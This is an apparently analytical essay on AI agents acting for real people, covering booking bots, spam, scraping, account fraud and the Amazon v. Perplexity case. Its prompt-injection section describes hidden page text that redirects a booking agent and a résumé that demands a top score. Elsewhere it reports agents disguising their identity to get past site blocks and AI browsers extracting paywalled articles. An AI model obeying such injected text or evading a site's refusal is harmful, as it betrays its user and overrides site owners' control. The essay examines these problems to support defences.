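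Programs are much better at this than people, and two kinds of business grew up around them. *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes resellers, which use learners' licence numbers to book slots and then sell the slots on, and cancellation checkers, which use bots to watch for a slot that suits a particular learner. Some checkers only send an alert, while others try to make the booking. A checker that tries to book is very close to a delegated agent, because a real learner has asked it for one test.

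The average wait for a practical driving test, by DVSA's measure, rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The pandemic backlog and a shortage of examiners explain much of the increase, but bots also made the booking system hard to use. Requests passing through its bot protection rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day a year later, and the practical-test site received over 94 million on the busiest day. Bot developers got around one key countermeasure within a day.

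It isn't clear how much of this traffic came from checkers and how much from resellers. But checkers could have produced traffic on this scale without any of them checking excessively. The service is open for 17 hours and 40 minutes a day, so if a million learners each had one agent looking for one test, and each agent checked every 20 minutes, they would make 53 million checks a day.

DVSA already limited each licence number to one booking at a time, similar to the remedy in the ticket example. The limit failed because nobody checked that the person booking was the licence holder. Third parties carried out more than 100 swaps in some learners' names, and businesses sometimes kept using a learner's number without the learner's knowledge. Of 21,656 people who answered the question in a DVSA call for evidence, 31% said they had used a third party, and some had paid up to £500 for a test that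 costs £62. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, so the true share may well be lower.

In response, DVSA banned all delegates, including human ones. According to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026), it has been against the law since 12 May 2026 for anyone but the learner, even their own driving instructor, to book a car test. Changing, swapping or cancelling someone else's test breaks the service's terms, and DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) confirms that third-party apps, bots and automated services break them too.

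A friend or relative can still help, but the government's guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, requires the learner to be with them at the time. So a mother may not book a test for her son when he is somewhere else, and an AI agent would not be allowed to either. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* reports an early count of 1,178 licence numbers suspended from online booking and seven business accounts suspended for continuing to use bots. Holders of the suspended licence numbers can still book by phone.

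The first results are mixed. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) compares the end of March with the end of July.

| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Median time between booking and taking a test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

More slots stayed open, but the typical learner waited longer. DVSA says it expected this, because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. If that explanation is right, the checkers had been helping some learners by moving them into slots that others gave up. By October the median wait had fallen to 10.3 weeks.

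These figures don't isolate the effect of the ban on delegates. Over the same months, DVSA also cut the number of changes allowed to a booking from six to two and limited moves to the three nearest centres, and in July it had 157 more examiners than a year earlier. In *Changes to driving test booking system May 2026*, the AA, a motoring organisation, doubts that the booking rules will substantially reduce long waits and asks for an unrelenting focus on examiners. This seems right, since adding tests requires examiners, and agents affect only who gets the tests available.

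The ban also harms people who did nothing wrong. Instructors complain that they can no longer see which slots are free. Some learners who need additional support can't easily manage a booking alone, and DVSA now plans to let eligible learners formally appoint someone to do it for them. This arrangement, introduced a few months after the agency banned delegation, would effectively be a delegation credential.

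One commenter on DVSA's post suggested a queue for each test centre. The agency replied that this would be a significant change, needing careful thought about fairness and operations. If a queue offered each cancelled slot to the next learner in line, a checker would have nothing to find, and DVSA could let mothers and agents join on a learner's behalf. But the booking system is almost 18 years old and the agency expects to replace it only between 2026 and 2030, whereas it could introduce a ban straight away.

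### Messages that somebody really sent

Spam involves the same problem, with a reader's time as the scarce good. For most of history, writing a letter took longer than reading one, so the sender's effort limited how much anybody had to read. People mostly wrote when they thought they had a reasonable chance of a reply. If a message costs the sender $c$ in time and money, and has a probability $p$ of winning something worth $v$, it is worth sending when

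$$p\,v > c.$$

An agent brings $c$, the time, effort and money the sender spends on each message, close to zero, so it becomes worth sending messages that will almost certainly fail. Each message still takes the reader as much time and effort as before.

Job applications are a simple case. If 1,000 people each apply for ten jobs by hand, and 1,000 employers have one vacancy each, the average employer receives ten applications and, at five minutes each, spends 50 minutes reading. If each person uses an agent to apply for 100 jobs, the average employer spends more than eight hours. There are still only 1,000 jobs, so the average application is a tenth as likely to succeed, which gives everyone a reason to send more.

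Something like this seems to be happening with job applications. The New York Times reported in June 2025, in *Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés*, that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year before. The figure includes applications made without AI, and a poor job market would also raise it, so AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. But most of these applications presumably came from real people who wanted the jobs.

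The evidence from software bug reports is more specific. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that a vast number of devices rely on. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about a fifth of the year's security reports to the project were AI slop, meaning plausible text with no real flaw behind it. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for perhaps half an hour, sometimes much longer. At those rates, the project spent at least 30 hours of people's time for each genuine vulnerability it found.

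A human check would have done little to help curl, because someone who asks a chatbot to find a bug and pastes the answer into a form is a real person and can pass any CAPTCHA. The project had been paying rewards for genuine reports, so submitting one was worthwhile even if it was unlikely to be accepted. Curl stopped paying these rewards at the end of January 2026. In terms of the formula, it reduced $v$ after giving up on raising $c$.

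Fake senders are a different problem, and proof of a real person would help a great deal against them. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its Internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions in the names of real people without their consent, and one college student had sent 7.7 million under invented names. Requiring each comment to include verifiable proof that a real person had authorized it would have excluded nearly all of these.

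Requiring a real person behind each agent would not have excluded 18 million comments from people who had each told an agent to write to the commission. Those comments would deserve more respect than the fake ones because each would reflect what somebody wanted, but the officials would have just as much to read.

### Limits and fees

Defenders of delegated agents can accept all this and still say that human checks are the wrong remedy. If the trouble is volume, the site should limit volume, with a quota for each person or a small charge for each message. Both apply equally to people and agents, so the site doesn't need to tell them apart. DVSA's limit of two changes, for example, hinders a reseller who uses human typists as well as one who uses a bot.

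This reply seems largely correct. Once agents can solve a CAPTCHA, it mainly burdens the people who still solve it by hand. But limits and fees also work only under certain conditions.

A quota for each person works only if the site can recognize a person who comes back, which DVSA couldn't do under its old limit. The quota must also cover enough sites. In the example above, an employer gains nothing by accepting only one application from each person, because each applicant already sends just one to each of 100 employers. Only a platform that handles applications for many of those employers could cap the total. Similarly, a quota at each project wouldn't stop someone who sends a single doubtful bug report to each of 500 projects. A quota also can't help when there are too many people, as with 10,000 fans and 1,000 tickets, so the site needs a fair way to choose among them as well.

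Fees work best when they cost careless senders more than careful ones, as a refundable deposit does. If a project charged $20 to file a security report and returned the money when the flaw was real, someone whose reports were right 5% of the time would lose an average of $19 per report, while someone who was right 80% of the time would lose $4. Restaurants can similarly charge for missed reservations, which would discourage a diner from letting an agent hold four tables until the evening.

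A flat fee works less well against resellers. A broker making $40 on each ticket will still pay a dollar to enter, and the fee will deter the poorest fans first. Charging unemployed people to apply for jobs would be worse, and few democracies would want to charge citizens for commenting on a proposed law. An official who receives a million comments would do better to group the ones that make the same argument and read each argument once. This works as long as the comments are treated as reasons rather than votes.

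## Scraping and account fraud: does a real person behind each agent prevent the harm?

Limits and fees help when the problem is too many requests, but scraping and account fraud can do damage with very few. A program that copies one article can pass it on to a million readers, and a thief needs only one login to empty an account. Site operators therefore care about what happens to content after it is scraped and who controls each account.

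The argument that agents should be let through because they act for real people looks promising for both scraping and account fraud. A program that fetches one page for one reader isn't copying the site, and an agent that logs in to a customer's account at the customer's request hasn't broken in.

### One page or the whole site

Suppose the diner asks which of three restaurants has the best reviews. The agent reads three pages and answers. A rival review site's crawler saves a copy of all 40,000 pages. Google, like Perplexity, distinguishes between the two in its documentation for site owners. It uses the term "fetcher" for a program that typically makes a single request for a user.

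AI bot traffic on behalf of users is growing quickly. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, crawling for training data fell by about 15%, while visits by bots that look things up for an AI's answers rose by about 33%. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a finding by the security firm HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year. Agent traffic must have started from very little, because training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

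Many of the larger totals reported for AI agent traffic are poor measures of traffic from agents acting for a real person. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* counts 17.7 billion "AI agent requests" in three months, up 45% on the previous quarter, but that figure includes Meta's indexing crawlers.

### Robots.txt

A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which programs should stay away from which pages. The file doesn't block anything, so it works only on programs written to follow it.

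Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* explains that early web servers were expensive and broke easily under load, so in the mid-1990s their administrators agreed on an informal way to direct crawlers away from parts of a site. The IETF later made it a standard. The standard describes crawlers only as "automatic clients", and most of its text is about programs that visit a whole site, so it's unclear whether it covers a program that opens one page because somebody asked.

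Several operators make exceptions to robots.txt, a site's rules for bots, when a person requests a page. OpenAI's documentation says that these rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, because a user initiates the visits. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" for the same reason. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, Perplexity takes this position too, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file. So an operator can serve its users and still respect robots.txt, though it will sometimes have to tell them that a page is off limits.

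The exemption is older than AI agents and fits the original purpose of the file, since one visit for one reader won't bring down a server. Google's list of exempt programs includes one that collects news feeds and one that makes link previews in text messages, and few people would want those to require a site's permission. But the list also includes Google-Agent, which navigates the web and takes actions for users. The exemption depends on a person making a request but doesn't limit how much they can request. A link preview involves one page, while an agent looking for a hotel might open fifty.

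These programs do at least identify themselves. OpenAI and Google also publish the network addresses they use, so a site can block them. Even when these programs ignore a site's posted request, they don't hide what they are, as an agent does when it ticks a box that says "I am not a robot".

How often programs ignore robots.txt depends on which programs you count. TollBit found that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, puts overall compliance at 98.5%. Both figures can be right, because search engines and marketing tools send much of the bot traffic and mostly obey the file, while operators that claim to be exempt from it ignore it.

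### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare based its accusation of stealth crawling, which prompted Perplexity's post on agents and bots, on a test in August 2025. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their content even though they had disallowed its programs in robots.txt and set up firewall rules to block both of its declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

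In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that Cloudflare staff then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. The staff put up a robots.txt file forbidding all automated access and blocked both of Perplexity's declared programs. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it answered with details of what was on them.

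When the block stopped a program that declared itself as Perplexity's, requests arrived from one that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. Across its customers' sites, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and another 3 to 6 million that it attributed to the disguised program.

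In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT's program, ChatGPT-User, stopped when it read the ban in robots.txt. When the testers removed the ban and showed a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other program tried to access the site in its place.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many companies. It said that the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated to Perplexity, and that it sent fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase, for specialized tasks. If that is true, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic by a factor of at least 60.

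This is a plausible explanation for the total, since requests from different customers look much alike when they leave BrowserBase, and Perplexity complains that Cloudflare wouldn't explain its method. But it doesn't explain the test domains well, because hardly anyone else knew they existed and Perplexity's answers included their content. The test requests could even have gone through BrowserBase, which Perplexity admits to using.

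But the test doesn't show bulk copying either. Cloudflare's staff had asked about the domains, so a real person was behind the questions, and by Perplexity's own definition these were fetches for a user. The site's owner had refused Perplexity by name, and Perplexity got the content anyway. Someone who accepts the whole case for user-requested fetching can still object to Perplexity changing its identity after being refused.

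Corral and colleagues add that the disguised program couldn't pass Cloudflare's challenges. So at that time, a human check would have stopped all the program's visits, including those made for real readers.

The comparison with ChatGPT is also out of date. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI has removed its statement that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. If Cloudflare repeated the test today, ChatGPT might well read the forbidden pages, though nothing in the new wording suggests it would disguise itself to get past a block.

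### What a fetched page costs the publisher

Serving one page costs a site a tiny fraction of a cent, but fetching pages separately for each user can take many more requests than copying them in bulk. A crawler that builds a database may copy an article once, and that copy can be used to answer a thousand questions. Perplexity says its user-driven agents don't store what they fetch, so a thousand readers asking about the same article could cause a thousand fetches. Not storing the page makes each fetch easier to defend as ordinary reading, but it also increases the load on the site.

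The larger cost is advertising. A person who opens a page sees the ads on it, and an agent reports the content without them. The publisher gets something back only if the reader then clicks through to the site, which seldom happens. Known Agents finds that about 0.1% of human visits to its sites come from AI chat, and that the share has fallen by 9% in the latest 90 days. It also reports that bots make 35% of visits and that AI assistants fetching pages for users account for 3.8% of bot activity. If the 35% is a share of all visits, assistants fetch about 20 pages for every person that AI chat sends back:

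$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.038}{0.65 \times 0.001} \approx 20.$$

This is a rough figure. One question can set off several fetches, and the count leaves out agents that look like ordinary browsers.

Whether the publisher is worse off also depends on whether readers would otherwise have visited the site themselves. Someone who asks an agent to compare three reviews might have read all three, but someone with a passing question might never have looked. The publisher loses advertising revenue if more of these people would have visited in person than now click through, and traffic counts can't show how many would have visited.

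Publishers' revenue is falling, though agents may have little to do with it so far. Association of Online Publishers figures reported by The Media Leader show that members' revenues fell by 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026 as search engines sent them fewer readers. Much of that decline presumably comes from search engines answering questions on their own results pages. But HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) found that publishers received a larger share of agent traffic in July than any other sector, so the problem could grow.

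A site also can't see what happens to a page after sending it. In October 2025, two researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's browser, Atlas, for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*. Both browsers produced it, according to CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). The ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that they couldn't, because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

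The browsers succeeded partly because their visits look like ordinary Chrome sessions, and partly because the magazine's paywall sent the whole article to every visitor and covered it with a pop-up, which hides the text from a person but not from a program. *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg don't send the full text until a subscriber logs in, so both browsers would have failed there unless the user subscribed.

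If the user does subscribe, the agent can read everything the user can. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train its models on the pages people view in Atlas, but the browser can remember "key details" from them, and CJR says it's unclear how much the company learns this way. When a subscriber opens an article, the newspaper can't tell whether the text is for one reader or will be added to a collection. Bulk scrapers take advantage of this. In a lawsuit quoted by Educated Guesswork, Google alleges that the scraping company SerpApi uses proxies "to make traffic look like regular user traffic".

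The premise that a real person behind each agent prevents the harm therefore holds up well for sites that don't depend on readers for their income. A restaurant wants as many people as possible to know its menu, so it loses nothing when an agent reads the menu to a customer. The premise is much weaker for a newspaper, which makes money from readers' visits to its site.

Newspapers could charge agents for access instead. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announces tools that let site owners see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. A charge of a cent or so per fetch could cover the load and replace the lost advertising, and the site wouldn't need to know whether a person had asked for the page. But the newspaper still wouldn't know whether the operator kept a copy. For that, it would need a binding promise from the operator and someone outside the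 company to check it.

### How an agent comes to look like a thief

Thieves can buy stolen passwords, so sites also look for other signs that a visitor is the account's owner. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* describes the usual checks. Gradient invests in companies that build such agents, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but these checks are standard. One looks for "impossible travel", such as a login from London followed by one from Oregon an hour later, because at least one of those visitors probably isn't the customer. Others rely on the same details of device, network and behaviour that invisible CAPTCHAs score.

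An agent can upset any of these, and it upsets more of them if it runs in the cloud.

| Signal | What reassures the site | Local agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The customer's usual laptop or phone | Unchanged | A machine that the site may never have seen |
| Location | The customer's usual city and network | Unchanged | A data centre, perhaps on another continent |
| Typing and clicking | Human speed and rhythm | The agent's own | The agent's own |
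| Timing | Pauses, and logging off when the person leaves | Can run without breaks | Can run without breaks |

A cloud agent that logs in with its user's password looks very much like someone who has stolen it, and this affects the site's alarms. In an invented example, thieves make 100 out of 100,000 logins. The site's checks flag 90% of the thieves' logins and mistakenly flag 1% of the owners'. That gives 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is correct, and the site can follow up each one by sending a code to the customer's phone.

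Now suppose that a tenth of the owners start sending cloud agents, and the checks flag 80% of those agents. False alarms rise to nearly 9,000, and only one in a hundred of those flagged is a thief. The site can keep challenging everyone it flags, which annoys thousands of honest customers, or it can stop treating these signals as suspicious, in which case thieves will send agents too.

Checks in actual use may be less accurate to begin with. Osmonbekov mentions a University of Bamberg study in which bot detection mistakenly partly blocked 7% to 15% of real traffic.

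Sites may have to deal with this soon. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, and that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten of DataDome's test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, and many sites have no reason to block bots from their public pages, so the 65.3% is less alarming than it sounds. The rise in login requests is more relevant, though it doesn't show how many of the agents had permission to be there.

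A check at login may also come too early. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes "hybrid" sessions, in which a person browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an assistant. The shop has correctly established that the customer logged in, but the assistant is now making the purchase.

Delegation partly addresses account fraud, because an agent that the account's owner sent isn't a thief. A delegation credential tied to the account could prove to the site that the owner sent the agent, and it would be better evidence than typing rhythm. But it wouldn't show whether the agent has since started following someone else's instructions.

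### When the page gives the orders

Prompt injection works because an AI model receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of words and doesn't reliably tell them apart. Educated Guesswork gives the example of an employer who asks a model to rate a job candidate. If the résumé begins with words that seem to finish the employer's sentence and ask for ten out of ten, the model may give that score. Attackers can make such text invisible to people or hide it in a picture.

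On the diner's booking site, a dishonest restaurant could add a sentence to its own description telling agents that their user now prefers this restaurant and would like the tasting menu. The agent would then book the wrong restaurant, even though the diner authorized the agent and the site did nothing wrong. Rival restaurants would lose too. Rescorla points out that this is hard for a browser to prevent, because the agent has to read the page to do its job. An attack that starts on one site and reaches into another, like Brave's demonstration against Comet, should be easier to contain. The browser could keep each site's text away from the passwords and sessions of every other site, though Rescorla says this is complicated to get right.

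The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the agent and the attacker. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude browser agent on 123 cases of this kind. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's defences and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a different test with an attacker that adapted its attempts. Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk.

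Low rates in a developer's own tests deserve some caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. For most of the defences, reported success rates for attackers had originally been near zero. By tailoring the attack to the defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. All of these results are more than a year old, and agents have improved since, but attackers have also had time to improve their methods.

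Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned product page and the attack works on 1% of them, the attacker controls agents in 100 real customers' accounts.

Rescorla replies that ordinary browsers have equally dangerous flaws. This is true of the damage each attack can do, but he weakens the reply by adding that an attack's price affects what it is used for. A flaw that lets someone take over a browser remotely is too valuable to waste on ordering an iPad from a stranger's Amazon account. If prompt injection turns out to be easy and cheap, such petty theft becomes worthwhile. Browser makers can also usually fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but nobody yet knows how to fix prompt injection completely.

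A better reply is that the agent should ask its user before doing anything important, as Perplexity says Comet's assistant does for purchases. If the diner sees "Table for eight, tasting menu, $400 deposit" on their phone and has to answer yes or no, the hijack fails. This seems the most useful protection available, and it takes the diner only a few seconds.

Requiring a person to approve important actions makes purchases by hijacked agents much rarer. If the agent writes the approval request itself, though, a hijacked agent can write a misleading one, so the browser or the shop should supply the price, the item and the delivery address. People who approve ten requests a day will also stop reading them. Approval does less to stop an attacker who wants information rather than goods, because reading someone's email doesn't look like an important action and may never trigger a request.

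### Who pays for a disputed order

Suppose a purchase still goes wrong and the customer tells their bank, "I didn't buy that." The shop can't tell whether a thief used the account, someone hijacked the agent, or the agent misunderstood and ordered twelve cases instead of twelve cans.

When a customer says an online card purchase was unauthorized, the bank normally takes the money back from the shop, unless the customer passed an extra check with the bank when paying. By the time the customer complains, the shop has often shipped the goods. If it makes $5 profit on a $100 item, it has to sell another 19 to make up for the $95 it lost.

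A shop can contest a customer's claim that they didn't authorize an order, often by showing that it came from a device and address the customer had used before. A cloud agent removes this evidence. A local agent preserves it, but the evidence then shows only that the order came from the customer's laptop, which would also be true if an attacker had hijacked the agent. The customer's instruction to the agent would settle the dispute, but it is in their chat with the operator, which the shop can't see.

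Rijo summarizes Cloudflare's complaint that the website ends up paying when someone disputes an order or abuses a password. Cloudflare sells its services to websites, so it sees the problem from their side, but customers can lose too. Under terms like Amazon's, a customer who only notices the twelve cases a month later may have to keep them. The operator, which chose the model and its safeguards, may pay nothing. Rudy Yang, a PitchBook analyst, told Osmonbekov that agents can't fully take part in the online economy until somebody solves payments and liability.

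A delegation credential would settle many of these disputes. If an order exceeded the credential's spending limit, the shop should bear the loss, because it could have refused the order. If the order was within the limit and the customer had approved it on their own phone, the customer should usually pay. It would make sense for the operator to pay for the remaining orders, which were within the limit but not what the customer wanted, at least when its agent misread a clear instruction or obeyed a stranger's. Of the three, only the operator can improve the agent.

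### The four harms together

The table assumes that the site can verify that a real person sent each agent, which few sites can do yet.

| Harm | What delegation settles | What it leaves | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalping | Nobody can buy under invented names | Agents beat people to scarce goods, and real people can buy for a reseller | Lotteries with one entry per person, and tickets that only the named buyer can use |
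| Spam | Nobody can send messages from invented people | Readers get more sincere messages than they can handle | Caps across a whole platform, and refundable deposits |
| Scraping | Fetching a page for one reader isn't bulk copying | The site bears the load, loses advertising views and can't see whether the operator keeps the page | Payment for each fetch, and binding promises about storage that an outsider can check |
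| Account fraud | An agent sent by the account's owner isn't a thief | The agent can look like one, hostile text can redirect it, and the shop may pay for its mistakes | Delegation credentials with spending limits, approval on the user's own device, and an agreed rule on who pays |

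## What the law lets sites demand

A shop that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to keep agents out. It can block them or forbid them in its terms, but agents can get around blocks and customers rarely read terms. Amazon therefore sued Perplexity, and the case is the main test so far of whether US law supports a site that refuses a customer's agent.

### From the first warning to the injunction

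In the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, before the Comet browser was released, that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. The companies later quarrelled over Comet's user-agent string, and Smith notes that they disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered it after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

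Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, its first lawsuit against an AI company over shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Congress wrote the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding financial or national security data, and later extended it to cover almost any computer on the Internet. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it if a violation costs the company at least $5,000 in a year.

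In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was a close call, then granted an injunction barring Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from customers' Amazon accounts until the court decided it. She found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Her ruling sharply distinguishes a user's consent from a platform's authorization, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. That distinction came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeal ruling that a user's permission doesn't override a site's refusal. Courthouse News reported that Chesney also thought a ban would do Perplexity limited harm because Comet would still work on other websites.

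The ban never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could ask for a longer pause, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, granted one. On August 4, 2026, three of its judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney.

### Why the customer was the one who entered

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization, obtained information and caused enough loss. Chesney had focused on authorization. The appeal judges addressed only access, and their reasoning has five steps.

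1. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word covers people and companies.
2. The assistant is neither. It is a tool, so the court has to ask who used it to gain access.
3. Accessing a computer means entering it, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
4. The browser on the customer's own computer sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that browser and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly.
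5. So the customer entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them.

Amazon reasonably objected that the clicks made for a customer should count as Perplexity's own actions. When a customer asks for a cheap kettle, Perplexity's servers, not the customer, determine the dozen clicks that follow. Similarly, someone who flies a drone through a warehouse window has arguably entered the warehouse, even if they did it from home.

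The judges answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions aren't enough "by themselves" to make Perplexity the one who entered. They left open whether it might exercise enough control in a case with different facts. This makes it hard to predict when a company will count as the one who entered, particularly since agents now do more with less instruction.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was a federal crime, its customers might have been helping to commit it. The judges doubted, rightly it seems, that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant.

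### What the ruling gives the delegated-human argument

The ruling supports one part of the delegated-human argument, that the person who sent the agent is the visitor, at least for a local agent under two anti-hacking statutes. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon warned in its declarations that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

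But the judges never reached the question of authorization, so they didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough when a site has refused. Their reasoning doesn't require the errand to be harmless or the agent to be honest. A scalper who runs a buying program on a laptop is also a person entering a site with a tool. If a local agent falsely ticks "I am not a robot", the customer's browser still sends the request, so the answer on access would presumably be the same.

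The ruling is also provisional. The court decided only that Amazon is unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and Smith wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. He added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

### Why a cloud agent might lose

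Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it used Facebook, with its users' permission, to send messages to their friends. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was at first enough for Power to think it was allowed in, but not after Facebook told it to stop.

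The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, then turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw the borrower out even though the friend lent the key. The comparison is a good argument that the customer's consent doesn't settle everything, although most shopping agents are closer to a minor nuisance than an armed threat.

The judges in Amazon's case left the earlier decision standing, but pointed out that the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, says the cases differ because Power's own systems reached Facebook, whereas everything Perplexity did passed through the customer's computer.

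A cloud agent looks more like Power, because its operator's servers request the pages. One example is Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon blocked in September. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that each copy runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta hosts. If Amazon sued Meta, it could argue that Meta's computers had accessed Amazon's after Amazon clearly refused. Cooley advises developers that an agent carries more risk if it doesn't relay its requests through the customer's computer.

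The operator of a cloud agent would still have a defence. In 2008 a federal appeal court in New York considered a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision kept on its own premises and its customers controlled from home. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A court could similarly decide that a customer who sends a cloud agent to an online shop is the one who accesses the site, wherever the browser runs.

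Until a court decides, using an agent to place an order may be lawful if the agent runs on a laptop but legally risky if it runs in a data centre, even though the order is the same. This difference also gives operators a reason to build local agents, the design least suited to signed requests.

Even against a cloud agent, a small booking site would probably need to refuse the operator directly before it had a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The court in *Power Ventures* said that breaking a website's terms, without more, doesn't make someone liable under the CFAA. In that case, Facebook had sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter. A small booking site has probably never heard of the company operating the diner's agent, so it is unlikely to have sent one.

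### Suing over terms and damage

To save its hacking claim, Amazon first asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to review the decision, arguing that the ruling applied the wrong standard of review and would dominate an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest bid, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

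Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as relying on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that "its own servers contradicted". If the disputed statement concerns how the assistant reaches Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the ruling depends on Perplexity's servers not accessing Amazon's.

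For a contract claim, Amazon would have to show that somebody agreed to its terms and broke them, not who entered a computer. This is easiest to show for customers, since they accept the terms when they use their accounts. The court's main finding helps Amazon here, because if the customer is the visitor, the customer also broke the rule about undeclared agents.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may not be "out of the woods". In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, and worries that if sites can enforce every barrier they write into their terms, ordinary people will face legal risk for visiting a site without first researching its rules. But he asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's clearly stated wish, since sites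 need some power to fend off attacks.

Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer for using an agent to buy a kettle. It would have trouble showing much loss, and the publicity would be awful. Closing the customer's account is easier and doesn't require going to court. For someone with years of orders and digital purchases, losing the account may also be worse than being sued.

A site with no agreement to rely on might sue for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had emailed thousands of Intel employees criticizing the company. California's Supreme Court ruled for him because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked, and annoyance at the content wasn't enough.

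This legal rule best matches the delegated-human argument because it depends on whether the visit did any harm. One agent booking one table would easily satisfy it, but many agents that slowed the booking site for everyone might not, even if each had an innocent purpose.

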